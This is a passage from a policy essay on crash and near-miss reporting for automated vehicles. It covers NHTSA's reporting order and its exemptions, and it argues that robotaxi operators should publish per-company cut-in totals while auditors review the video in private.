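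An American order, described in NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), gives companies five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to a hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. For fully automated vehicles, the same deadline applies if a vehicle has to be towed away, and companies must also file monthly reports of many less serious crashes. In May 2026, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the reporting for another three years and was planning a rule to make the reporting permanent.

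NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because this would increase the burden on companies. It also exempts most crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated one and causes no more than $1,000 of damage. This excludes many uninformative reports of bumps to parked cars. But if drivers started following robotaxis too closely, minor rear-end crashes might well be the first sign in any crash data, and many of them would go unreported.

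The American order therefore doesn't require evidence that other road users have changed. The UN rules will not automatically fill this gap. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each participating country is expected to start its own process for adopting them, and can give notice that it cannot do so.

### Should operators have to publish the data?

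Publishing the data would let other people find mistakes. Researchers could compare cut-ins on Waymo's cars with those on human-driven cars only because Waymo had released recordings, and readers of the resulting paper can see that two of its distance measures are inconsistent. Companies otherwise publish relatively little. Liu and colleagues describe companies' disclosures about testing as limited, with the details often inaccessible.

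Companies also depend on one another's data. A pedestrian who learns that it is safe to step out in front of one company's robotaxis may do the same with another's. The second company's safety case then relies on habits that the company did not create and, if it has just arrived in the city, could not have measured. Cities also have reason to want this data, because people may carry these habits over to human-driven cars.

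Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that strong oversight depends on mandatory incident reporting. In an earlier statement, the organization complained that NHTSA's revised order did not do enough about companies that underreport crashes. Voluntary publication would presumably increase underreporting, since companies with bad numbers could choose not to publish them.

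The time that reporting takes is a good argument against making staff write up every near miss, but a much weaker one against publishing totals that software can count. NHTSA estimates that companies already spend 19,208 hours a year on its crash reports.

The risk of manipulation is more serious. A company could reduce close cut-ins by making its cars follow other traffic too closely for anyone to get in. This would improve the published figure but use up the safety margin, so regulators would need to require companies to report their cars' following distances as well as the cut-ins.

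Publishing the data could also encourage people to exploit the cars. A table of the shortest distances at which the cars stopped for pedestrians would help engineers, but it would also show pedestrians how late they could step out. Raw video shows passers-by who never agreed to be filmed, and it may reveal how a competitor's software works.

As a compromise, Perren and colleagues suggest that the regulator share each manufacturer's comparison only with that manufacturer and publish statistics for all vehicles together. This protects companies, but the combined statistics could hide that people had learned to exploit one company's cars. It would be better to publish monthly totals for each company, with the distance driven, the city and the software version, and keep the video private. An auditor could then watch a random sample of the recordings to check that the software is counting real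 cut-ins.
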